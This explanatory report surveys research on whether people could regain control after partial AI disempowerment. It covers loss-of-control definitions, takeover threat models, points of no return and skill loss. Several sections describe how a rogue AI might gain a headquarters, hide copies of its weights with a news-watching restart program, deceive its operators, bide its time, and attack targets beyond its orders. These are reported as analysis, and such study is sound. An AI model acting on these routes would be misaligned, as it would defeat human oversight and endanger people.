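# Could humans still take effective counter-action after partial disempowerment by AI?

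## What is partial disempowerment, and what would count as recovery?

AI systems now do work that people used to do, and some researchers fear that these systems could end up permanently outside human control. Most of the literature on this danger is about preventing it, by training AI systems to do what their developers intend and catching the ones that don't. A smaller literature, most of it from 2025 and 2026, covers what people could do afterwards. That question is most open when the loss of control is incomplete. *Partial disempowerment* means that humans have lost effective influence over some important systems or decisions but keep it over others. The *remnant* is the people and institutions still able and willing to resist. *Counter-action* is anything the remnant deliberately does to restore lost control, such as voting, striking, shutting systems down or using armed force.

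### What it means to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives one of the most broadly backed definitions. It defines *loss of control* as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, still quotes. The newer wording is more useful for discussing recovery because it separates cases where control could still be regained from cases where it could not.

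In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a response framework on that distinction. Where regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for *containment*, which stops the AI from acting freely or spreading, and then for *neutralisation*, which removes it so that it does not return when services are restored. Where regaining control is impossible, only work done before control is lost can help.

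The boundary between very difficult and impossible recovery can move. Gruetzemacher argues that some otherwise permanent losses would instead be very difficult to reverse if robots needed regular cryptographic authorisation from human-run sites to keep working, or if every large power plant had a physical shutdown that no cyberattack could bypass. Whether recovery is impossible also depends on the kind of counter-action. People whose strikes no longer put pressure on anyone might still be able to cut a power line, so this report defines a *point of no return* as the time after which a stated kind of counter-action can no longer restore human control. People might live on indefinitely at the margins even if they could never regain control.

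"Extremely costly" covers a wide range too. At the mild end of Gruetzemacher's scale, containment disrupts at most a single data centre. Further up, authorities shut down cloud regions or cut networks. At the top, they switch off power and production across wide areas, which would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Humans could thus regain control through measures that are themselves catastrophic.

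Some definitions of loss of control include much smaller events. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a paper on autonomous software agents, counts a loss of control at time $t$ if an agent executes an action $a_t$ outside the set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ that its operator has authorised in the current state $s_t$, the action changes something in the outside environment, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Deleting a single file without permission would qualify if no safeguard stopped it. Engineers can check this definition against records of what happened, which is a major advantage, but it includes losses that someone might reverse in a minute by restoring a file.

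*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and derives three bands from the result. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss is as severe and permanent as human extinction. Stix and colleagues also found that the two definitions with the most consensus disagreed about recovery. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that a loss is irreversible, while the 2025 wording of the Safety Report suggested that recovery might be impossible. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scope as too uncertain, so their scale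 has no obvious place for a humanity that survives for centuries without its former influence.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that researchers discuss losing control at length without establishing what control is. The paper defines it as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". Nobody controls whether they win the lottery, because nobody can win it reliably, or whether the sun rises, because it rises whatever anyone does. On this view, people stand to lose control over the things they care about, such as a dependable food supply, and control over AI systems matters only as a means to those things. Having the means is not always enough, since a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. In one of the paper's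 examples, from December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an Amazon Web Services environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours, though no person or AI had seized control.

Control in this sense comes in degrees, and we always have to ask who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show this. With four flooded compartments, the ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York, but the iceberg opened five and the crew lost the ship. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America alive, while most died.

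This account's weakness is its breadth. A lorry driver who skids on a wet road would count as having lost control, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses of this general kind are not new. The Safety Report's definition better identifies the dangerous cases, but this account is more useful for deciding what recovery should achieve, since a society could bring every AI system under control and still be unable to feed itself.

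People disagree about how close any of this might be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to be met: AI systems can undermine human control, they have a propensity to use that capability, and they are deployed somewhere that gives them the chance. In February 2026 it judged that AI systems lacked the capability, partly because AI agents still consistently failed on longer tasks.

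That part of the assessment has aged quickly. METR (November 2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that public models now complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI (September 2026) counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. At Google DeepMind AI writes most production code, although about 88% of code changes still need a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

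### Sudden or gradual, adversarial or accidental

Losses of control differ in how fast they happen and in whether anything is working against the people who want control back.

A sudden loss of human control might take hours or weeks, while a gradual one takes years. The extreme form of gradual loss, *gradual disempowerment*, is a slow decline in human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any need for an attack. Whatever the speed, Gruetzemacher calls a loss adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental when it results from how people and machines are organized. An accidental loss can come from dependence, when people rely on AI for so long that they forget how to run the infrastructure or can no longer agree to switch the AI off. It can also come from fast interactions between AI systems. Many systems trading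 or bidding against one another could exhaust a power grid or a market's cash before any human understood what was happening, much as automated trading has caused flash crashes.

The Safety Report similarly distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control, and limits its main discussion to the active kind. Gruetzemacher uses the report's definition but applies it to both kinds.

Disempowerment can be sudden or gradual, and either adversarial or accidental. An AI that has just copied itself out of a laboratory is a sudden, adversarial case, and a market cascade is sudden and accidental. Gruetzemacher's "slow capture", in which institutions hand over one function after another while human skills decline, is gradual and accidental. The gradual, adversarial case is easy to overlook. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that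 mostly behave well, do useful work and spread through the economy while they wait for a chance to act together. For years, this would look just like ordinary adoption from the outside.

Accidents and adversaries call for different remedies. An accident stops once someone breaks the connections that feed it, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a steep fall or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher instead recommends a series of deliberate, increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

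This works less well for slow capture, which the framework classes as an accident. A trading halt is triggered when prices fall by a set percentage. Institutional dependence that builds up over a decade has no comparable trigger, and by the time anyone wanted to shut the AI systems off, hospitals and payment systems might depend on them. Gruetzemacher concedes that the distinction between the two kinds of response needs more work.

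### Surviving, resisting and recovering

Arguments about whether humans could recover from a loss of control often move from the claim that some people would survive to the claim that they could fight, and then to the claim that they would regain control, although each claim needs separate evidence.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate biological survival from the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and both of these from human agency, by which they mean practical influence over where civilisation is going. Humans might remain numerous and well off and still lose that influence for good. Their notation helps to keep the present apart from the prospects. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$, a number between 0 and 1, stands for how much effective influence people have at time $t$. The chance of avoiding permanent loss is

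$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^c \mid F),$$

where $F$ is some dangerous AI-driven process, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of human agency, and the superscript $c$ means that it does not happen. Nobody can measure either quantity yet. But they can clearly come apart. A country under siege may have very little influence and good prospects of relief. More worryingly, $H$ can sit near 1 while $Q$ falls month by month, because people still run nearly everything and an AI is rapidly acquiring the means to stop them.

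Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, published in Astral Codex Ten, describes a scenario in which humans survive but don't recover. It starts from a forecast of fast but continuous AI progress. People hand most of the economy to AI systems that turn out to be only mostly aligned with human wishes. By luck, the AIs' aims differ enough that they find it useful to keep markets and laws going. Humans end up somewhat like Native Americans in the modern United States. They are poor and have little power, but they are alive, protected by the same laws as everyone else, and partly self-governing. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, put the chance of something like this working at about 5%.

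Alexander argues that the United States does not strip Native Americans of what they still hold partly because they could do enough damage in a last fight to make it not worth the trouble. Humans might have the same protection until the AIs' lead in technology, wealth and numbers became too great for the threat to matter. Until then, they would be resisting with some success, because they would be deterring an attack, but they would not be regaining anything they had lost.

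For recovery, people must also be able to decide again what the lost systems are for, and to change their minds later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this need not mean rebuilding today's institutions. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery both by how fast it restores services and by whether it leaves humanity free to change course. A recovery that left power concentrated in a few hands would therefore be inadequate.

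### An AI with territory of its own

As an intermediate case, suppose a *rogue AI*, one that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users, holds six data centres, the power plants that supply them and three factories that make robots and electronics. Governments, armies and nearly all of the world's people remain outside its control.

The case is adapted from Karnofsky, who calls such a place an "AI headquarters" and describes several ways an AI might get one. Human allies who had been deceived, threatened or paid could buy the land and rent the servers, so that everything officially belonged to people. The AI could also fake the records of a company's data centre and work there undisturbed, or make a deal with a government. The headquarters might then have enough weapons and allies that outsiders would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack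 many small countries, and the AI's intentions could stay ambiguous for a long time. The headquarters would not need much space. On the estimates Karnofsky uses, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

In this scenario, some people have lost much more than others. People who live beside the factories may have lost control of their electricity and their safety, while a farmer on another continent has lost nothing noticeable. Governments still command their armies and collect taxes, but they can no longer guarantee that a hostile power is not arming itself, which is one of their main purposes. Karnofsky sees the headquarters as a stage on the way to defeating everyone else, so the situation is unlikely to stay as it is. Much would depend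 on whether the AI was *self-sufficient*, able to maintain itself and grow in number without human labour, or still needed people outside to sell it parts.

In a full recovery, governments would cut off or seize the sites, remove every copy of the AI that had escaped, and only then restore networks and services. Removing the copies would be the hardest step. Gruetzemacher sketches how an AI could split its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, across ordinary consumer devices and leave behind a program that monitors the news. The program would restart the AI when reports suggested that people were relaxing containment, and the AI could then learn from its failed attempt. A full recovery would also have to give political control back to the public. If generals retook the factories but kept their emergency powers, they would have neutralised the AI, but most people would have no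 more control than they had before the generals acted.

Partial recovery could be a blockade. The AI would keep its buildings but have no network links or new chips, and people would carry on with their lives while keeping it under permanent guard. Or governments might destroy all six sites and still keep consumer devices offline for years, because nobody could be sure the copies were gone. Gruetzemacher thinks containment alone is enough for rebuilding to begin, though rebuilding would be much easier with the AI removed. People would again set and reach most of their own goals. But they would be constantly tempted to reconnect, and the AI would have good reason to keep quiet until they did.

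Recovery fails most obviously if the factories turn out robots faster than the blockade wears them down, until the AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else and stay dominant. Armed groups might still hold out in the mountains for decades. Recovery can also fail after the AI has lost. If governments blacked out a continent to cut power to six data centres, and the water and food systems never fully recovered, people would have got rid of the AI but lost control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, of nearly everything they cared about. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society that has not recovered by a given date may simply be slow, and anyone who calls the failure permanent has to explain what would keep blocking recovery.

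## Why do some people think a surviving resistance could always win?

Many people think a surviving resistance could always win because an AI that held a few data centres and factories would still face the armies of the rest of the world. People could cut its power or, if it guarded its buildings, bomb them. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021), a review of a draft report on AI risk, gives one of the more concrete versions of this view. It proposes sending the US Navy to intercept chip shipments and using Tomahawk missiles to destroy a rogue AI's data centres. On this argument, no AI could take over without a large share of the world's computing power, which people can physically keep away from it.

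Aschenbrenner was confident because of how the world already handles dangerous actors. He gave the example of China, which he considered badly misaligned. It has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but competition with other countries keeps it in check. He also expected governments to overreact to AI, if anything, and pointed to their suspension of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic.

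Even so, Aschenbrenner put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 20% if AI systems had already done enormous damage while seeking power. The claim that a resistance could *always* win is much stronger.

### Five things that would have to be true

For a remnant to win by its own efforts, it needs all of the following:

1. The AI depends on things people can reach, such as power lines, chip factories or human workers.
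2. People can organise without the AI noticing in time to stop them.
3. Enough people act together.
4. The AI cannot rebuild or retaliate faster than they act.
5. They have time to finish before any of the other conditions lapses.

Even a secret and united movement would achieve nothing by striking against an AI whose robots already did all the work. If the AI could read every message, the police might arrest the organisers before the strike. If only a few hundred people turned up, they might black out one data centre while everyone else kept the others running. And if the AI could answer each blackout by cutting off a city's water, people might give up even though the blackouts were still doing damage.

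The last two conditions are closely linked. Suppose an AI has 100 robot factories and adds 10% a month, while people can destroy 12 a month. If people started immediately, they would destroy all the factories in about a year and a half. If they waited seven months, the AI would have nearly 200 factories and would be adding almost 20 a month, so the same effort would fail.

An argument that needs five premises is weaker than it feels. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold only 59% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, all five would hold only 33% of the time. But multiplying like this can mislead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report that Aschenbrenner was reviewing, warns that people tend to underestimate how correlated the premises are, and that a conclusion can be true even when a premise is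 false. Both points apply here and favour the remnant. For instance, an AI that still needs millions of human workers probably has no robot army to retaliate with.

Some of the premises also have substitutes. A government with a working army doesn't need secrecy, because it can attack openly. A handful of engineers might achieve as much as a mass movement if they had access to the right power stations. Friendly AI systems could do the work of missing people, defend the remnant's communications and hunt for copies of the rogue AI.

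Reach is harder to replace. People who could not affect anything the AI needed might still negotiate with it, and Carlsmith considers arrangements in which humans share power with AI systems they cannot correct. He thinks the situation would already be dire by then, and probably unstable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. Nothing can replace time, though containment could give people more of it.

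### How AI systems could win by numbers

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes is awkward for optimists because he assumes so little about the AIs' intelligence. Each AI can do only what a person working remotely can do. He starts with several hundred million copies, which would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more of themselves on the same chips, until there were billions. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

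Karnofsky accepts that the AIs would have a harder time if people could unplug their servers. But he expects that there would be enough AIs to set up a headquarters safe from shutdown, and people could then no longer reach what the AIs depended on. The AIs could also multiply quickly and so rebuild faster than people could act, and any human allies they bribed or deceived would divide the people still resisting. He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would help much, because AIs could start fighting quickly once they saw a chance of winning together, as people do in civil wars and revolutions.

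Karnofsky suspects that building only a few AI systems could be more dangerous than building many, because a single AI could then copy itself with little competition for server space.

This argument depends heavily on the assumptions that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate to do it. Cold Takes openly adopts both for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for a later post. Its numbers also come from a forecast in which training a human-level AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky gives good reason to fear a united population of AIs, but he doesn't show here that AIs would unite.

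### Decisive strategic advantage

The older argument starts with an AI far more capable than any human. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), imagined one that could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people and invent cheap weapons that would overpower armies. Such an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then let people organise openly, because nothing they did would make enough difference. This argument is mainly an objection to the premise that the AI cannot rebuild or retaliate fast enough.

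Many countries and companies have had a lead over their rivals, and none has taken over the world. In his written replies to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith agrees that the theory has to answer this objection. He suggests that advanced AI would make far more powerful technology available and speed up technological change so much that a lead of ordinary length could be worth much more than it is now. He calls it a straw man to say that this requires someone to suddenly build a superintelligence in a garage.

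Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would leave no human survivors. In their view, once it had machines of its own, it would not need people and would have uses for the resources that keep them alive. It would also have a reason to kill any survivors, because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. If it expected to lose an open fight, it would keep cooperating until it expected to win. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would attack, but a beginner can't predict the best chess program's moves either and can still be quite sure of losing to it.

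If their argument is right, the time premise fails, because people would never have a period in which they knew they were in a fight and could still win it. There would also be no survivors, though the other premises assume there are some. The chess comparison is less convincing for the early stages. Both players in chess start with the same pieces, and people do beat the best programs if those programs start with enough pieces missing. A new AI would begin with no factories or soldiers of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that it could get them quietly, by being useful or by deceiving people. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the economy it would need and how closely people were watching.

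### Catching the problem after deployment

Carlsmith disagrees with the optimists and with the most confident pessimists. In his report, he considers what happens after people deploy AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He calls noticing and preventing this power-seeking *correction*. Correction can be trivial, as when a laboratory sees an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very difficult, as when an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

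Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The second-to-last figure, 0.40, is the one that matters for recovery. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that, once power-seeking AI systems had caused over a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), the problem would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good. That implies a 60% chance that it would not. Aschenbrenner's 20% was his estimate of the same chance. Carlsmith called his figures unstable at the time, since low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his total from about 5% to over 10%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the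 reasoning behind them has lasted better.

Carlsmith argues that whether an AI succeeds in seizing power depends on the opposition as well as on the AI. An AI that outperforms the best individual experts might still lose to a large organisation with good tools. To hack its targets, it would have to beat the security of its own time, which other AI systems might have improved. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large industrial projects are hard to hide. In open war, an AI could keep backup copies of itself and would be immune to biological weapons. It might also have no "return address" to threaten with nuclear retaliation. But humans would have an advantage because almost all of the world's infrastructure is designed for them.

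Carlsmith also expects each serious failure to provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped turn several countries away from nuclear power. But he worries that people would fix only the symptoms. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. People could then win every visible contest for years while the underlying problem became more dangerous. More capable systems would also make fewer of the clumsy early attempts that give people warning.

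In later work, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on takeover being *easy*, meaning that the AI is almost certain to succeed and has many ways of doing it. If success is uncertain, the AI has to consider what it would lose by failing. In the simplest version, suppose an AI values a successful takeover at $S$, a failed attempt at $F$ and continued cooperation at $C$, and expects to succeed with probability $p$. Trying is worthwhile only if

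$$pS + (1-p)F > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C-F}{S-F}.$$

If the AI values success at 100, cooperation at 60 and failure at 0, it should try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it had just one or two routes, such as hacking data centres or lying to its operators, training it to avoid those acts might be enough to stop it. If it had a thousand, it could probably find one that its training had not covered.

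This makes the optimists' task easier in one respect, because a resistance that could not win a war might still make an attack too risky for the AI, as long as the AI had something to lose. But that would protect only what people still held. To take back what they had lost, they would have to threaten the AI with something worse than returning it, and an AI that expected to be destroyed either way would have little reason to back down.

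### Would other AIs side with humans?

Aschenbrenner thought the best reason to expect correction was that there would be other AI systems besides a rogue one. Other countries would have their own, and companies would have specialised ones for cyber defence. Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly simple to tell one system to fight another, even if getting it to share human values was hard. American and Chinese military AIs, for example, would have orders to defend against each other. For humans to lose, all these systems would have to go wrong in the same way and deceive people together, perhaps for a decade, without any of them exposing the others.

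Carlsmith answered that many competing AIs could disempower humans without cooperating. Humans fight each other constantly and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in their own future. He imagines several powerful AIs that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They might keep one another in check indefinitely while humans became too weak to compete with any of them. A balance of power among AIs would help people only if people, or AIs that reliably worked for them, were strong enough to be part of it.

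The two also disagreed about how likely it is that many AIs would go wrong at once. Carlsmith argues that AIs can share a flaw without sharing a plan. If nobody has worked out how to build an AI that does not seek power, every powerful AI will seek it, whether it was built in Beijing or San Francisco. People who use such an AI as a soldier have to keep it under control while giving it more resources and independence so that it can win. If they could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the original problem.

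Karnofsky's answer to the balance-of-power argument on Cold Takes depends on a stronger assumption, that AIs with different goals from humans would coordinate against them. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke into the servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, provides a little evidence about how groups of AI agents behave. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes the agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, with some sacrificing themselves so that the group would succeed. He writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) adds that, according to some observers, people had switched off some of the safeguards. The incident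 is evidence against the hope that agents will always get in one another's way, but these agents came from one company, so it is little evidence of whether a Chinese military AI would join an American one.

Carlsmith doubts that AIs would form a single bloc. If progress is slow enough and power is spread widely enough, he expects complicated bargaining between humans and moderately powerful AIs, which he finds somewhat reassuring. An AI might expose another's plans if people could offer it something worth having. He calls this kind of help a temporary fix at best, because it fails once AIs no longer need anything humans can offer.

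A surviving resistance would also have to know which AIs to trust. In an undated *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher warns that developers are losing the ability to test how models act when the models believe nobody is watching, because models are becoming more aware of their circumstances. The researcher writes that models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. If this is right, people might not find out that an AI was working against them until they had given it the means to hurt them. Narrow tools, such as a program that only detects network intruders, would be safer to rely on, but Carlsmith doubts that they could match a rogue AI that makes long-term plans.

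### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that the danger from AI was close. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces their posts. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen within a few years.

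OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that its AI agents did three days of work for every one that its human researchers did. Pachocki expects AI to be improving itself within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences, as paraphrased in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

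Critics replied that the companies were exaggerating to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to dismiss people who have seen unreleased models, though they call the warnings vague and impossible to check. The warnings are better evidence of what insiders fear than of how well a resistance would do. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were writing about extinction, which would leave nobody to recover. Their position is closest to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, but their posts give odds and dates without explaining how people would try to fight back or why they would fail.

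In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar flaws might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to clear. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would increase as AI became more powerful. People might well recover from that, at great cost. They would have lost only partial control, keeping their armies and power stations but having to organise without a network they could trust. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers have to make all of these choices before control is lost.

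## When would it become too late to act?

People could lose their last chance to stop an AI takeover years before any AI holds power. In *The date of AI Takeover*, a post published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2020, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should focus on what he calls the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it by much, more than on the day AI systems start giving orders. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who similarly thinks that when a harm is delayed, as with climate change, we should focus on the time when people can still do something about it.

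Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could become too late to act. In the first, a laboratory has built a superhuman AI and still keeps it confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon build their own. There is too little time to convince the rivals of the danger, and only another unaligned AI could oppose the ones they release. The conquest might take years, but people could no longer change how it ended. In the second, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and improve faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They make so much money that political opposition defeats any proposal to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion. Factions with more money and data use it to dominate public debate, until nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

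In the last two examples, people still run the power stations and could physically switch the AI systems off, but they can no longer get enough people to agree to it. These losses may be less final than Kokotajlo suggests, because a serious accident could change public opinion faster than any campaign. The first example is harder to escape, though it also assumes that no government would seize the rival laboratories.

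### A different deadline for each kind of action

A reader objected in a comment on the post that a point of no return exists only relative to a type of intervention. Suppose a 1 kg ball falls from rest and someone wants to catch it in a net. Its momentum grows by 9.8 kg·m/s every second, so a net that can absorb 19.6 kg·m/s will work for the first two seconds, and a net twice as strong will work for four. When it becomes too late to stop the ball therefore depends on which net is available. Similarly, people might still be able to cut a power line after their strikes had stopped working.

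The same reader doubted that anyone could find a single date for AI, since people lose influence through so many separate events. Kokotajlo had partly conceded this in the post, where he wrote that influence might fade over several years and might already have begun to. In the discussion, he agreed that the date depends on what people can do, but thought most readers already knew that. He also explained that he measures the loss from people's current influence. On that definition, people who have already lost most of their influence can still have a point of no return ahead of them.

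Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an even earlier point. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), quotes him as saying that a transition occurs when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the control problem. Russell thinks this transition is much harder to perceive than the loss of control itself. Most of the people he talks to believe it has already happened.

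That evidence is informal, and people could still reverse the transition, because a long enough pause in AI development would give researchers the time they lack. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that safeguards may still be adequate even if AI capabilities change faster than institutions can respond, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can delay a release. Russell's date also concerns prevention. A remaining group of people trying to remove a rogue AI would not first have to work out how to build a safe one, so they might still succeed long after that date.

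### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a deadline works. Suppose usable human capacity, meaning everything people can still deploy against a rogue AI, starts at 100 and halves every four years as people lose skills and access. The capacity needed to regain control starts at 10 but doubles every year. A weaker intervention, perhaps one that a single country could carry out alone, draws on a capacity of 40, which also halves every four years.

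| Years from now | Usable capacity | Weaker intervention | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 84 | 34 | 20 |
| 2 | 71 | 28 | 40 |
| 3 | 59 | 24 | 80 |

The full effort stops being enough when

$$100 \times 2^{-t/4} = 10 \times 2^{t}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\log_2 10}{1.25} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}.$$

If the response takes a year to carry out, people have to start it within about 1.7 years. The weaker intervention no longer works after 1.6 years, so if it also took a year, they would have to start it within about seven months.

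People would probably not feel that they were running out of time. The last moment to begin a year-long response would be at 1.7 years, when they would still have more than twice the capacity they needed. At two years they would have a capacity of 71 and need only 40, but a year-long response begun then would finish when they had 59 and needed 80. Even when the two curves cross, people would still have 63% of their original capacity.

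In the example, slowing the AI gains more time than stopping people's decline. If people stopped their own decline, the deadline would move from 2.7 years to 3.3. If they instead slowed the AI so that the capacity needed doubled only every two years, they would have 4.4 years, because the AI's growth accounts for most of the shrinking gap between the capacity people have and the capacity they need. In reality, neither curve would be this smooth. The capacity needed might jump when the AI no longer depended on human workers, or drop if someone found a flaw in its software.

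Nobody would know such curves in advance, so a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

$C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and $E$ is any of three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse or lasting disempowerment. $Q$ is the chance of avoiding all three after the catastrophe. The second part covers gradual losses without such a catastrophe.

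$Q$ can fall even as the world becomes safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 75% chance that people would recover from one, which makes the chance of permanent loss 5%. A new safeguard then halves the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Because it mostly prevents the milder catastrophes, the chance of recovering from one that still occurs drops to 60%, but the chance of permanent loss also drops, to 4%.

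### Why undoing a change can take more than preventing it

A gust of wind can capsize a small boat, and the boat stays capsized after the wind drops. This is an example of *hysteresis*, in which a system's condition depends on its history as well as its present circumstances. In such a system, removing the cause of a problem may not undo it.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, builds a mathematical model in which human skill behaves like this. The quantity $z$, between 0 and 1, is people's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, and it changes at the rate

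$$\dot z = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z.$$

The first term is learning and the second is forgetting, with speeds set by $\eta$ and $\rho$ respectively. The variable $s$ is how much people still explore problems for themselves, which falls as they let AI do it for them. The exponent $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so people need existing skill to build more. For example, a hospital full of experienced surgeons can train a new one much faster than a hospital with none.

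Battu illustrates the model with values that do not come from data. With these values, human capacity slides from 95% to 50% as AI use rises to about 58% of its maximum. Beyond that level of use, capacity collapses towards zero. If people notice when capacity has reached 20% and cut AI use back to 50%, capacity keeps falling, even though it would have settled at about 71% if use had never exceeded 50%. To recover, they have to cut AI use below 40%. If capacity has already fallen below about 5%, even giving up AI is not enough, and people need apprenticeships or some other deliberate retraining.

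The trap depends on the assumption about $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were between 0 and 1, relearning would be relatively strong at low levels of skill and people would recover smoothly. Battu proposes an experiment to test whether the trap is real. Researchers would bring groups of workers to the same level of AI use by different routes, then give them unfamiliar problems. If the groups did equally well, their history would not matter and the model would be unnecessary.

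Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a similar trap and argue that people who had lost nearly all their skill would recover extremely slowly even without AI. They estimate the recovery time as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is the normal learning rate and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ represents the ability to relearn from nothing. That is a hundred times the normal learning time, $1/\alpha$. But their own equation implies a much faster recovery if people stop delegating completely. Every bit of skill they regain speeds up the next, so they go from nothing to half of full capability in about $4.6/\alpha$. The greater obstacle in this model is that people keep delegating while the AI is better than they are.

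Governments might face a financial version of the same problem. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) defines a *reversibility threshold* as the point beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Rebuilding would need so much sustained funding that it would lose out to the AI systems already doing the work, though a government that treated recovery as an emergency might still pay for it. Sahoo expects the threshold to shift with how fast AI progresses, how deeply institutions delegate to it, and which parts of an institution have lost their skills.

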